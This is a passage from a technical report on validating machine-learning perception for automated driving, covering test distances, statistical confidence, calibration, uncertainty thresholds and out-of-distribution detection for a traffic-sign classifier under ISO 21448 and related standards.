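Developers can also search for triggering conditions in simulation. The method in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates scenes and records a triggering condition whenever the simulated system violates a safety constraint. It describes scenes by object positions rather than realistic images, so it is much better suited to finding conditions such as hidden obstacles than glare on a sign.

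A learned classifier may also have weaknesses that no expert would suspect. Hoss and colleagues warn that these could lead to more critical behaviour than the causes experts usually suspect, such as bad weather. The developer should therefore run the actual classifier on recorded drives and examine every place where it reports a stop sign that isn't on the map.

### Testing known hazardous scenarios

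The developer turns each triggering condition into concrete tests. According to Patel and colleagues, the vehicle passes or fails based on its response. To test low sun behind a sign, the developer could vary the sun's height and the car's speed, and require that the car never brake falsely for more than 340 ms.

The developer also has to know how often low sun occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is reasonable if the probability of those scenarios meets the validation targets.

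Each kind of test leaves something open:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How new software classifies real images | How traffic would have reacted to different braking, or what a different camera would have recorded |
| Simulation | How the car responds to thousands of variants, including dangerous ones | Whether real images would cause the same errors, unless tests have confirmed the sensor model |
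| Test track | How the real car responds to a rare event, several times over | How often the event occurs, or how the car copes with the clutter of a real street |
| Road driving | How often errors occur in ordinary traffic | How the car handles events too rare to come up during the test |

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers commonly replay recorded drives after a software change. If the camera's resolution or mounting position changes, they need new recordings. Simulation avoids the need to record again, but current models of sensors and surroundings are not accurate enough to replace road driving. On a test track the sensors are real, but rain is hard to reproduce.

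The number of passed scenarios also doesn't translate directly into a distance driven without false braking. To convert one into the other, the developer needs to know how often each scenario occurs and whether the collection covers everything that matters. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage. A neural network can also fail in a case that lies between two passed tests, because it may react strongly to a slight change in the image.

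### How far to drive without a false activation

For unknown scenarios, ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". The usual method is to drive a long way and count false activations.

If false activations occur independently and at a constant average rate of one per D km, their number over a distance d follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of having none is:

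P(0) = e^(−d/D)

The developer chooses d so that a function exactly at the limit, with D = 500,000 km, would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a false activation. This is what 95% confidence means here:

e^(−d/500,000) ≤ 0.05

d ≥ 500,000 × ln 20 ≈ 1.5 million km

A function that brakes falsely more often would be even less likely to pass.

The developer can instead plan a test that allows one false activation. With x = d/500,000, the probability of at most one is e^(−x) × (1 + x), which falls to 5% at x ≈ 4.74, or about 2.4 million km.

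The longer test is less likely to reject a good function:

| True rate of false activations | Chance of passing with none allowed in 1.5 million km | Chance of passing with one allowed in 2.4 million km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 500,000 km | 5% | 5% |
| 1 per 1 million km | 22% | 31% |
| 1 per 5 million km | 74% | 92% |
| 1 per 10 million km | 86% | 98% |

A function with half the permitted error rate would fail either test more often than not. To be fairly sure of passing, a manufacturer needs a function with about a tenth of the permitted error rate.

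The developer must choose between the two tests before starting. Suppose the plan allows no false activations, one occurs, and the developer extends the test to 2.4 million km. A function exactly at the limit could then pass either the original test or the extended one, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues say that after a failed test, the developer has to start a new one and may first have to modify the system.

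ISO 21448 doesn't specify a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in the standard's example at 67%, and reaching that level here would require only about 550,000 km. They also say that 99% confidence would require 4.6 times the distance, but that is the distance relative to 63% confidence. Relative to 67%, it is about 4.2 times.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

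- **Independent events.** One false activation must not make another more likely. A bridge that always makes the car brake violates this assumption if the test route passes it every day.
- **Representative driving.** Suppose the function brakes falsely once per 10,000 km in snow and once per 5 million km otherwise. If 5% of driving is in snow, the average is one false activation per 193,000 km, far above the permitted rate. A test without snow would still have a 74% chance of passing.
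- **Unchanged software.** Thirty test cars that each cover 50,000 km a year need a year for 1.5 million km. If the developer retrains the classifier halfway through, neither half is long enough by itself. Replaying the earlier recordings can help if the camera is the same.

### Why frames are not independent samples

Counting camera frames instead of kilometres overstates the amount of evidence, because frames of the same sign are not independent. Suppose a car passes 100 signs in an hour and records 150 frames of each, and the classifier makes no errors. If all 15,000 frames were independent, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.02%. With 100 independent signs, the limit is 3%.

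But frames of the same sign tend to be wrong together. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent samples that n frames are worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ is the correlation between errors on frames of the same sign. If ρ is only 0.1, the 15,000 frames provide as much information as about 940 independent frames, and if ρ is 0.5, as much as about 200. A test without errors provides no data for estimating ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each approach to a sign as one observation.

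Even separate approaches can have too much in common to count as independent evidence. A 500 km route with two signs per kilometre has 1,000 signs. A car that drives it 3,000 times covers 1.5 million km but sees only those 1,000 signs. The repetitions provide evidence about different weather and traffic, but almost none about unfamiliar signs. Approaches on the same drive also share the weather and any dirt on the lens. To judge the effect of rain, the developer should therefore count separate rainy drives.

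Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply a similar rule to a monitor that decides whether to intervene in an automated car's driving. They count decisions rather than camera samples, but still call independence an approximation at best, because successive decisions can depend on the same situation.

### Shortening the distance

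Betschinske and colleagues review ten ways to reduce the driving and conclude that none is free of gaps or other substantial shortcomings.

The example already includes one of these savings, because the limit covers all false activations, not just the 10% assumed to end in a collision. Counting collisions directly would require driving 15 million km, ten times as far. However, the result now depends on the 10% assumption being correct.

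A developer can also count earlier events in the chain that leads to a false activation. An AEB might often wrongly predict a collision but not brake, because the prediction disappears in time. If at most 1% of these false predictions lead to braking, the AEB can make one per 5,000 km and still meet the required error rate. Driving about 18,000 km without a false prediction is enough to show with 97.5% confidence that it makes no more than that.

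However, the developer also has to demonstrate that at most 1% of false predictions lead to braking. Showing this with 97.5% confidence, so that the two results together give 95%, takes about 370 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At one false prediction per 5,000 km, collecting them on the road would take about 1.85 million km, more than the original test. Betschinske and colleagues discuss using recordings from older vehicles instead. This could save a lot of driving, but the developer would have to show that the older cameras produce the same kinds of false prediction.

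Other methods have different prices:

| Method | How it saves driving | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Two channels, such as camera and radar, must both be wrong, so each can have a looser target | The developer must show that nothing upsets both |
| Demanding routes | Test cars drive where errors are likely, and the developer corrects the result for this choice | Nobody has yet shown how to make the correction for whole routes |
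| Extreme value analysis | The developer measures how close the function came to braking falsely and extrapolates from the closest cases | The result depends heavily on how the developer measures closeness |
| Sequential testing | The developer evaluates the data continuously and can carry on after a false activation | The guarantee against passing a bad function holds only if the developer sets strict enough limits |

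Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing needed, but if the channels' errors are not independent, the tests can miss an error rate far above the limit. If the limit for both channels being wrong at once is one situation in a million, and their errors are independent, each channel can be allowed to be wrong in one situation in 1,000. About 3,000 situations without an error are then enough to test each channel. But if one situation in 10,000 causes errors in both, the combined error rate is at least 100 times the limit, and a test of 3,000 situations has a 74% chance of including no such situation.

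Extreme value analysis has given good results for collisions, with much less driving than the simple count requires. It seems less suited to a classifier that suddenly, confidently and wrongly reports a stop sign, because such an error may have no near misses before it.

Leaving out driving in which the function is switched off is a much safer way to reduce the test distance. If an AEB system works only up to 80 km/h and half of the distance is driven faster than that, 750,000 km at lower speeds provide the same evidence as 1.5 million km of mixed driving.

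### Starting from earlier evidence

The driving test does not use anything the developer knew beforehand. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates. The developer then updates the prior with driving data.

The choice of prior can shorten the required test distance by over a third without any additional evidence. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the test without false activations still takes 1.5 million km. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to very low rates, it takes about 960,000 km. Betschinske and colleagues sensibly recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

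Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a complete prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits. Suppose earlier tests justify 90% confidence that the function brakes falsely at most once per 5 million km. In the least favourable case, the function either only just achieves this or, with 10% probability, is only just worse than the limit of one per 500,000 km. After d km without a false activation, the confidence that it meets the limit is:

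0.9 × e^(−d/5,000,000) / (0.9 × e^(−d/5,000,000) + 0.1 × e^(−d/500,000))

Confidence reaches 95% after about 415,000 km. With a starting confidence of 50%, reaching 95% would take about 1.6 million km, so the difference is due entirely to the earlier evidence.

Salako and Muhammad investigate whether this method still gives conservative estimates when records show that a classifier failed but not how. In their model, each decision is correct, a false positive or a false negative, and the failure rate is the sum of the two error probabilities. Before testing, the assessor in their example is 90% confident that at most about one decision in nine billion is wrong, and wants 95% confidence in a looser limit.

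Ignoring the type of error makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after a single failure it matters a great deal. In one case, the classifier makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the assessor knows the type of error, restoring 95% confidence takes about ten trillion further correct decisions. An analysis that ignores the type requires only about a thousandth as many, which is far too optimistic.

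The result also depends on which error probabilities the assessor has ruled out beforehand. If the assessor allows that a good classifier might never produce false positives, a single false positive could mean that this classifier isn't a good one. The lowest justifiable confidence then drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Salako and Muhammad avoid this by assuming that each type of error has at least a tiny probability, here 10⁻¹⁵, but the assessor needs evidence for that assumption too.

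They also find that if decisions may not be independent, the lowest justifiable confidence at first rises with the number of correct decisions but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors could mean that the car stayed in easy conditions.

These numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad don't connect them to kilometres or collisions. The sign classifier's developer should record the type of every error, the software version and the conditions, because the developer may not be able to interpret the first failure without them.

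### How a test set goes wrong

All these calculations assume that the developer can recognise an error and that the test data are new to the classifier.

Leakage occurs when training data also end up in the test set. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test images show physical signs that also appear in the training images. If the classifier is right on 99% of those and on 93.3% of the rest, its measured accuracy is 95%, although it is wrong on nearly 7% of new signs. Tabernik and Skočaj prevented this by keeping all photographs of each physical sign in the same set.

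Developers can also leak information from the test set into the system. Hoss and colleagues warn that repeated use of one test set can gradually tune the system to it. If 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 95%, the highest-scoring one could reach about 96.3% on 1,000 images by luck. The developer should therefore keep a separate test set for the final version.

Wrong labels become a problem when the target is very strict. The limit of one false stop sign per million signs allows only three among the 3 million signs along 1.5 million km. If people mislabel one sign in 1,000, the same data contain 3,000 wrong labels.

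Staff can check every case in which the label and the classifier's output differ, but this doesn't reveal errors that appear in both. Labels often come from the same camera images that the classifier uses, so a sign hidden by fog can be missing from both the labels and the classifier's output. An independent source, such as a second sensor or a drone, helps only if it is more accurate than the system under test.

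Counting false braking on the road avoids labelling millions of signs, because the people in the car notice hard braking. But somebody still has to decide whether the braking was justified. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to work out what would have happened without it, and their answer depends on how they model the other drivers.

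Finally, a classifier can meet the target overall and still be wrong often in a rare condition. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test signs have snow on them. If the classifier is wrong on 40% of those and 0.5% of the others, its overall error rate is 0.9%, which meets a target of 1%. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose stating the conditions in each performance requirement, so that the classifier has to meet the target in snow as well.

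To show an error rate below 1% in one condition with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300 independent approaches without an error. Testing the 252 combinations of camera problems would therefore take about 76,000 approaches, which is a lot of work but feasible. Testing all 80 million combinations would be impossible, so the developer has to select those that are common or dangerous enough to matter.

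## Using the component's own estimate of uncertainty

Most learned classifiers give a confidence score with each output, such as "stop sign, 90%". If a classifier makes too many errors, its developer can have the vehicle ignore outputs with low scores. This reduces risk only if wrong outputs tend to have lower scores than right ones, including in rain, snow and other conditions where errors are common.

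### Three kinds of uncertainty

The word "uncertainty" can mean at least three things in discussions of the sign classifier:

| Kind | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | A distant sign fills so few pixels that a 30 looks like an 80 | A better camera, or waiting until the car is closer |
| The model's lack of knowledge | No training image showed a snow-covered sign | More varied training images |
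| The assessor's doubt about the safety claim | The test drives may have avoided the roads where the car brakes falsely | More or better evidence |

Engineers often call the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. Burton and Herd (2023) focus mainly on the third in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. They call it assurance uncertainty and define it as a lack of knowledge about whether the argument for a system's safety is complete and valid.

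A confidence score can at least partly reflect the first two kinds of uncertainty, but not the third. For example, the classifier could output "99.9%" for every sign on a test route even if the assessor has good reason to doubt that the route was representative.

Burton and Herd grade assurance uncertainty on four levels. For example, a developer might claim that the classifier reports at most one false stop sign per million signs. At level 1, the number of errors varies by chance from one test to the next. At level 2, the test provides limited data, and the developer can express the resulting uncertainty as a confidence interval. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete, for example whether the tests included snow, which a narrow confidence interval does not show. Level 4 concerns whether the developer understands how the system and its surroundings work, including which errors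 actually lead to crashes. Statistics can largely deal with levels 1 and 2, but levels 3 and 4 depend increasingly on judgement.

ISO 21448 covers the first two kinds of uncertainty as limits of perception, and the third by requiring evidence "with sufficient confidence". However, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) points out that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and doesn't state what holds in another.

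ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with uncertainty more directly. It has a clause on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and another on metrics and thresholds. It covers the assessor's doubt separately, in a chapter on assurance arguments. An August 2024 draft also included examples of "assurance claim points", which mark where an argument needs extra justification. According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of the possible inputs and to report this to whoever develops the larger system.

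More general standards may follow. BSI has published a notice of a proposed international standard that would set out guidance and requirements for quantifying uncertainty in all kinds of AI systems.

### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right. For example, about 90% of outputs with a score of 90% should be correct. The invented scores below are for the test on 1,000 sign images, in which the classifier was right 950 times.

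| Confidence score | Outputs | Right if calibrated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 891 | 885 (98.3%) |
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 45 (75%) |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 20 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 969 | 950 |

This classifier is overconfident. The total is off by only 19 outputs, but at a score of 99% it makes 15 errors instead of the expected nine. Burton and Herd warn that a neural network's usual scores, which add up to 100% across all classes, do not necessarily indicate the probability that the output is correct.

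The developer can correct the scores by testing the classifier on separate images and replacing 99% with 98.3%, 90% with 75%, and 60% with 50%. The corrected scores are closer to the classifier's actual accuracy, but the classifier still makes the same errors.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful. A classifier that gave every output a score of 95% would be perfectly calibrated here, but its scores would be no help in finding the 50 errors.

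Calibration can also be right on average but wrong in the conditions that matter. Suppose 20 of the 900 outputs in the top group are for snow-covered signs, and ten of those are wrong. The corrected score of 98.3% is then far too high for these 20 outputs, only half of which are right, and slightly too low for the other 880.

One remedy is an "uncertainty wrapper", a separate program that estimates the classifier's uncertainty. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a wrapper that sorts inputs into groups with a decision tree and estimates the uncertainty for each group. The developer has to calibrate these estimates on representative data that was not used to build the tree. If snow were one of the factors in the tree, the wrapper could give the 20 snowy signs a score of 50%. The wrapper can also check whether the car is where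 the classifier is meant to work, for example from GPS coordinates.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, 2023) applied an uncertainty wrapper to series of traffic-sign images. Combining the classifier's successive outputs improved its accuracy, and using information from the series improved the uncertainty estimates.

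More elaborate methods of estimating uncertainty aren't always better. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detction* (2025) summarises a comparison of four methods on six datasets, in which the simplest performed best.

### Rejecting doubtful outputs

With an uncertainty threshold, the vehicle ignores every output whose uncertainty is above a chosen value. If the uncertainty is 100% minus the original confidence score and the threshold is 5%, the vehicle keeps the 900 outputs with a score of 99% and ignores the other 100. The error rate among the remaining outputs falls from 5% to 1.7%, but 65 of the 100 ignored outputs were correct.

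Suppose the rejected outputs include 20 of the 24 false stop signs and 12 of the 40 stop signs that the classifier had recognised correctly.

| Stop signs | Without threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 24 | 4 |
| Real signs missed, out of 50 | 10 | 22 |
| Precision | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 56% |

The braking function never receives the 12 real signs that the threshold removes, so the threshold more than doubles the number of missed signs. The remaining four false reports per 1,000 signs are still 4,000 times the limit of one in a million. This threshold would therefore be unacceptable for the braking function because of both the missed signs and the false reports.

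*Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in tests of detectors that flag corrupted images and probable misclassifications. The detectors discarded a very large share of the images that the classifier would have got wrong, but sometimes also discarded images that it would have got right. The paper concludes that such detectors can make sign recognition more reliable. Whether they make a particular vehicle function safer depends on what happens after an image is discarded.

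In the other uses, a person can deal with a rejected output. Staff check the photograph for the inventory, and drivers choose their own speed if the display or speed assistance has no reading.

A moving car with a braking function has no neutral option when its perception component reports high uncertainty about a stop sign. If the car ignores the detection, it will fail to stop for a real sign, but if it brakes, it may be braking for an advertisement. It can wait for more images, but at 50 km/h it travels almost 5 metres while the camera records ten more frames, and if the sign is covered in snow, the uncertainty will probably stay high.

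### Whether a threshold works in other conditions

A developer usually chooses a threshold using recordings from certain places and weather conditions. Patel and Jung tested whether such a threshold still keeps errors within a limit when the conditions change. They studied cars in lidar data rather than traffic signs, but the same question arises for any component that rejects its own doubtful outputs.

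#### The detectors and the limit

Each detector in the study is an ensemble of four PointPillars neural networks trained from different random starting points. The ensemble reports a car only if at least three networks place a box there. Patel and Jung then calculate two measures of uncertainty. The spatial indicator is high if the networks' boxes for the car differ in position and size. The existence indicator is high if the networks assign low confidence to there being a car.

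A detection counts as wrong if its box does not sufficiently overlap a car that people marked in the data. For each frame, Patel and Jung calculate the share of wrong detections among those that pass the threshold, and they limit the average of this share over all frames. This average can differ greatly from the share of wrong detections in all frames combined. If one detection passes in the first frame and is wrong, and nine pass in the second and are all correct, the average share is 50%, although only one of the ten detections is wrong.

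Patel and Jung used 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% as their main limits, and 5% and 10% only to explore how the test behaves. They set all five before calculating any outcomes, but did not derive them from an acceptance criterion for a vehicle.

#### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

Learn then Test is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee. The developer tries a list of candidate thresholds on recorded data, starting with the strictest. For each candidate, the developer calculates a bound p on the probability of a result this good if the true average share of wrong detections were above the limit α. If the measured share A in n frames is below the limit, p is the smaller of these two values:

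e^(−n × h), where h = A × ln(A/α) + (1 − A) × ln((1 − A)/(1 − α))

e × P(X ≤ nA)

Here X is the number of wrong frames in n independent frames, each wrong with probability α, and nA is rounded up to a whole number. A candidate passes if p is at most 5%. The developer stops at the first candidate that fails and uses the last one that passed.

With 1,000 frames and a limit of 1%, a measured share of 0.5% gives p ≈ 18%, so the candidate fails even though that is only half the limit. A measured share of 0.2% gives p ≈ 0.7%, so the candidate passes.

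The chosen threshold then meets the limit with at least 95% probability. This guarantee requires independent frames, and it covers only data with the same mix of distances, weather and places as the recordings.

#### Changing the conditions

Patel and Jung used the validation data of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They chose thresholds in one condition and applied them unchanged in another:

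- from near to far cars and back, with the boundary at about 35 m in KITTI and 21 m in nuScenes
- from clear weather to rain and back, using only daytime recordings from nuScenes
- from one dataset to the other, with a separately trained detector for each

In the new condition, a target was "applicable" if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average share of wrong detections was within the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval was above the limit, and "not determined" otherwise. Each analysis was repeated with five random divisions of the recordings into data for choosing a threshold and data for testing it.

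#### Results counted in frames

If every frame counts as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes showed whether the target was applicable. The table lists how many of the five divisions resulted in "not applicable".

| Change | At a limit of 1% | At a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial indicator | All five | All five |
| Near to far | One, on KITTI with the spatial indicator | At least four, for at least one indicator |
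| Far to near | Three, on nuScenes with the existence indicator | None |
| Clear weather to rain | None | At least four, for at least one indicator |
| Rain to clear weather | None | None |

A threshold that the developer chose for one condition can therefore meet a limit in that condition but exceed it in another. There were too few frames to choose a threshold for the two strictest limits, 0.1% and 0.01%.

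Thresholds that still met the 1% limit in the new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen for the new condition did little better, with a median of at most 33%. From KITTI to nuScenes, the spatial threshold rejected almost all detections but still met the limit, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones.

Even these percentages overstate the detector's performance, because they leave out cars that fewer than three networks found. On nuScenes, the ensemble found only 40% of the marked cars, so if a threshold kept 29% of those, the path-planning software would receive only about 12% of the marked cars. Patel and Jung trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time, so a production detector should do better. Even so, their conclusion that the developer also needs a limit on missed objects is convincing.

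#### Results counted in recorded sequences

Because frames from the same recorded sequence are not independent, Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each sequence as one observation. Only five of the 240 outcomes were then conclusive. All five were "applicable" and came from nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 10%.

This doesn't show that the thresholds work well in new conditions, because there was too little data. At a limit of 1%, the developer needs at least 299 independent sequences without a wrong detection to choose a threshold, and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation data contain 150 sequences, 24 of which show rain in daylight, and KITTI has 45 sequences in total.

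The results for frames therefore suggest a problem but don't prove it. Patel and Jung also ran a check in which they kept whole sequences together when dividing the data, but still counted frames. Every change that had given "not applicable" in at least four of the five divisions did so again. The pattern is thus less likely to come from having neighbouring frames in both parts of the data, although the stated error probability is still not guaranteed.

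#### Why the ranking score missed the change in rain

Researchers often judge an uncertainty estimate by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than every correct one.

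| Change | AUROC | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

The AUROC fell with distance, as a warning sign should. In rain it rose slightly, even though the average share of accepted detections that were wrong increased from 9% to 17%.

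AUROC measures only how well the estimate ranks detections, and does not depend on what share of them are wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of the correct detections and 10% of the wrong ones in any weather. If 33% of all detections are wrong, 5.8% of the accepted ones are wrong. If rain raises the share of wrong detections to 42%, the share among accepted detections rises to 8.3%, although the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same.

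The wrong detections in rain were spread differently over the frames, which further raised the average per frame. Patel and Jung caution that the rain may not be the cause, because the rainy recordings come from different places with different traffic.

The spatial indicator's scale differed between the datasets, with a median for correct detections of 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. The threshold chosen on nuScenes at the 10% limit was therefore too lenient for KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. The indicator still separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI than on nuScenes.

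#### What a developer can do about it

A developer could use a separate threshold for each condition, but the vehicle then has to identify the current condition. The box around a detected car gives its distance, but identifying rain requires a rain signal, which can be wrong. Alternatively, the developer can choose one threshold that passes in all conditions. For near and far cars, this never produced a "not applicable" result, but it rejected more of the correct detections of near cars.

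If the data are insufficient, Patel and Jung recommend treating the condition as unverified and recording more sequences. For the sign classifier, a threshold chosen on dry roads remains unverified for snow until the developer has tested it on enough separate snowy drives.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that chooses from a fixed list of classes will assign one even to an object that isn't on the list. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports this for a 41-class traffic-sign system designed for in-vehicle computers. The system labelled a large blue board as a "direction" sign with 52% confidence, although the board's layout and lettering differed substantially from the training examples. A confidence threshold would probably catch this case, but neural networks can also assign high confidence to inputs that are nothing like their training data.

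Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detection, points out that a system may mistake an unknown object for a known one or miss it completely. If the system misses a sofa on the road, it produces no detection whose uncertainty could be estimated. Missed objects don't lower the scores that researchers usually report, including AUROC, so a detector of unfamiliar objects can score well even when the system misses an object in the car's path.

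Such detectors can also reject too many familiar inputs. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) tested three detection methods on four networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. When set to reject 95% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, an unfamiliar collection of photographs, the methods also rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar images. With one of the networks, all three methods mostly rated random noise as more familiar than real photographs.

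These percentages come from fairly old methods tested on everyday photographs, so they don't apply to road signs. Newer methods seem to cause fewer false alarms. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows road scenes in which earlier methods mark tree trunks as unfamiliar objects and the new method does not. The new method also detects armchairs and fallen branches. However, a few successful scenes are weak evidence that it would meet a limit of one false activation per 500,000 km.

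Henriksson and colleagues argue that the ISO 21448 process should lead to a requirement for such a detector. Their results make this hard to accept as a general rule, because a detector that rejects half of the familiar images could do more harm than the rare unfamiliar object.

Unfamiliar surroundings may be easier to recognise than a single unfamiliar sign. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) compares batches of images with the training data and calculates an uncertainty between 0 and 1 for each batch. Ten batches of German traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. The method separated the two sets well, though house numbers are easy to tell from traffic signs. It was calibrated on batches of 50 images. A car that passes two signs per kilometre needs 25 km to collect images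 of 50 different signs, so the method is far too slow for deciding whether to brake for the next one.

Burton and Herd raise the more basic problem that developers can't precisely define an unfamiliar input without first defining all the familiar ones. Nobody can fully specify, for example, what a pedestrian may look like. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so there is little data on how well a detector catches them, and it is often unclear whether an error happened because the input was unfamiliar or for some other reason. Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests with synthetic images, and experiments to find out how often unfamiliar inputs cause errors. They also suggest changing the task so that the system has to detect every obstacle, whether or not it is a person, because the car can then brake for a large object in its path without recognising what it is.

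## Where the standards' assumptions fail for learned components

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 rely on assumptions that hold reasonably well for handwritten software. At least seven of them fail for learned components, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Assumption | Where the standards rely on it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can fully specify the function | The starting point of ISO 26262, and the release decision in ISO 21448 | Mostly argument |
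| Developers can review software and test it unit by unit | The software part of ISO 26262 | Argument, and experiments in which similar training produced different networks |
| Errors follow from conditions that people can name | The search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448 | Experiments with altered images |
| Redundant channels fail independently | The rules for sharing a requirement between elements in ISO 26262 | Argument and worked examples |
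| Future inputs resemble the test data | The validation in ISO 21448 | Measurements on several datasets |
| Repairing one weakness leaves other behaviour unchanged | The improvement cycle in ISO 21448 | Experiments with one training method |
| Perception has an output of its own | The chain from error to harm in ISO 21448 | The design of some driving models |

### Functions that nobody can fully specify

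*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the methods behind a BMW system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses potholes to illustrate the assumption in ISO 26262 that the intended functionality is safe. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for potholes, hitting one at speed is not a malfunction, so the standard leads to no safety requirement for it.

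ISO 21448 partly closes this gap by treating an incomplete specification as a functional insufficiency. But Koopman and Widen observe that it still relies on developers being able to make the specification complete enough before release.

Developers use learning for tasks they can't specify in detail. Nobody can list rules that pick out every pedestrian from the pixels of an image, so developers collect labelled examples. Burton (2022) describes this as using training data in place of a detailed specification of safe behaviour.

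If a behaviour is too complex to specify, it is unclear how a developer could define the conditions under which it is safe. Burton calls this the "specification paradox" in a talk on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. Using test data from the same source as the training data makes the problem worse. If the training images include nobody in a wheelchair, the test images may not either, in which case the test will not reveal the omission.

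Traffic signs are easier to specify than pedestrians because the law prescribes the shape, colour and lettering of a stop sign. But the law doesn't describe every way a real sign can look when it is faded, tilted or half hidden. It also doesn't list all the lookalikes that don't apply to the driver but can cause false braking, such as a stop sign on the back of a lorry or one that faces a side road.

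The paradox rests on argument rather than measurement, and it isn't entirely specific to learning. *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning* argues more broadly that most complex functions in an open world are impossible or too expensive to specify completely. However, a programmer who writes rules by hand has to produce at least a partial specification that an assessor can read, while a set of training images contains no written specification.

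An assessor could test how much the developer has specified by having two groups of people label the same images using the developer's instructions. If the groups disagree on 2% of the images, the instructions don't define what counts as a stop sign in those cases. A limit of one false stop sign in a million signs would then have no clear meaning.

The best reply is to specify what the car needs instead of what objects look like. Burton's example is a requirement that, in any sequence of N images, the component detect each pedestrian within a critical range accurately and often enough to avoid a collision. The developer can derive N from the braking distance. Someone must still decide which objects in the test images are pedestrians, although that matters less if the car has to detect every obstacle. This simplification doesn't work for signs, because a car can't treat every sign as a stop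 sign.

### Review and testing against requirements

For a simple safety function at ASIL B, Werling and colleagues apply the methods of ISO 26262 in the usual way. Developers analyse the code for defects without running it, and they test it until every line and branch has run.

These methods work when the code determines the behaviour. A neural network's code consists mainly of multiplications and additions that run for every image, so a tester could execute almost all of it with a single photograph. Whether the network outputs "stop" depends on its weights, which are learned numbers, often millions of them. No single weight corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check.

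Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch say in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that developers are left with mostly statistical tests, which treat the neural network as a black box. Such tests can't prove that the network is right on all inputs. *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning* notes that such a proof needs a specification, and that nothing formally justifies generalising from a finite set of examples.

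According to Werling and colleagues, the approach of ISO 26262 is also to resolve every identified error, which is practical for programming mistakes. They contrast this with a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m. Intensive testing will always reveal violations of this requirement, even if developers improve the perception system. If the developer of the sign classifier had to resolve all 50 errors in the test on 1,000 images, and then all the errors in the next test, the classifier would never be ready for release.

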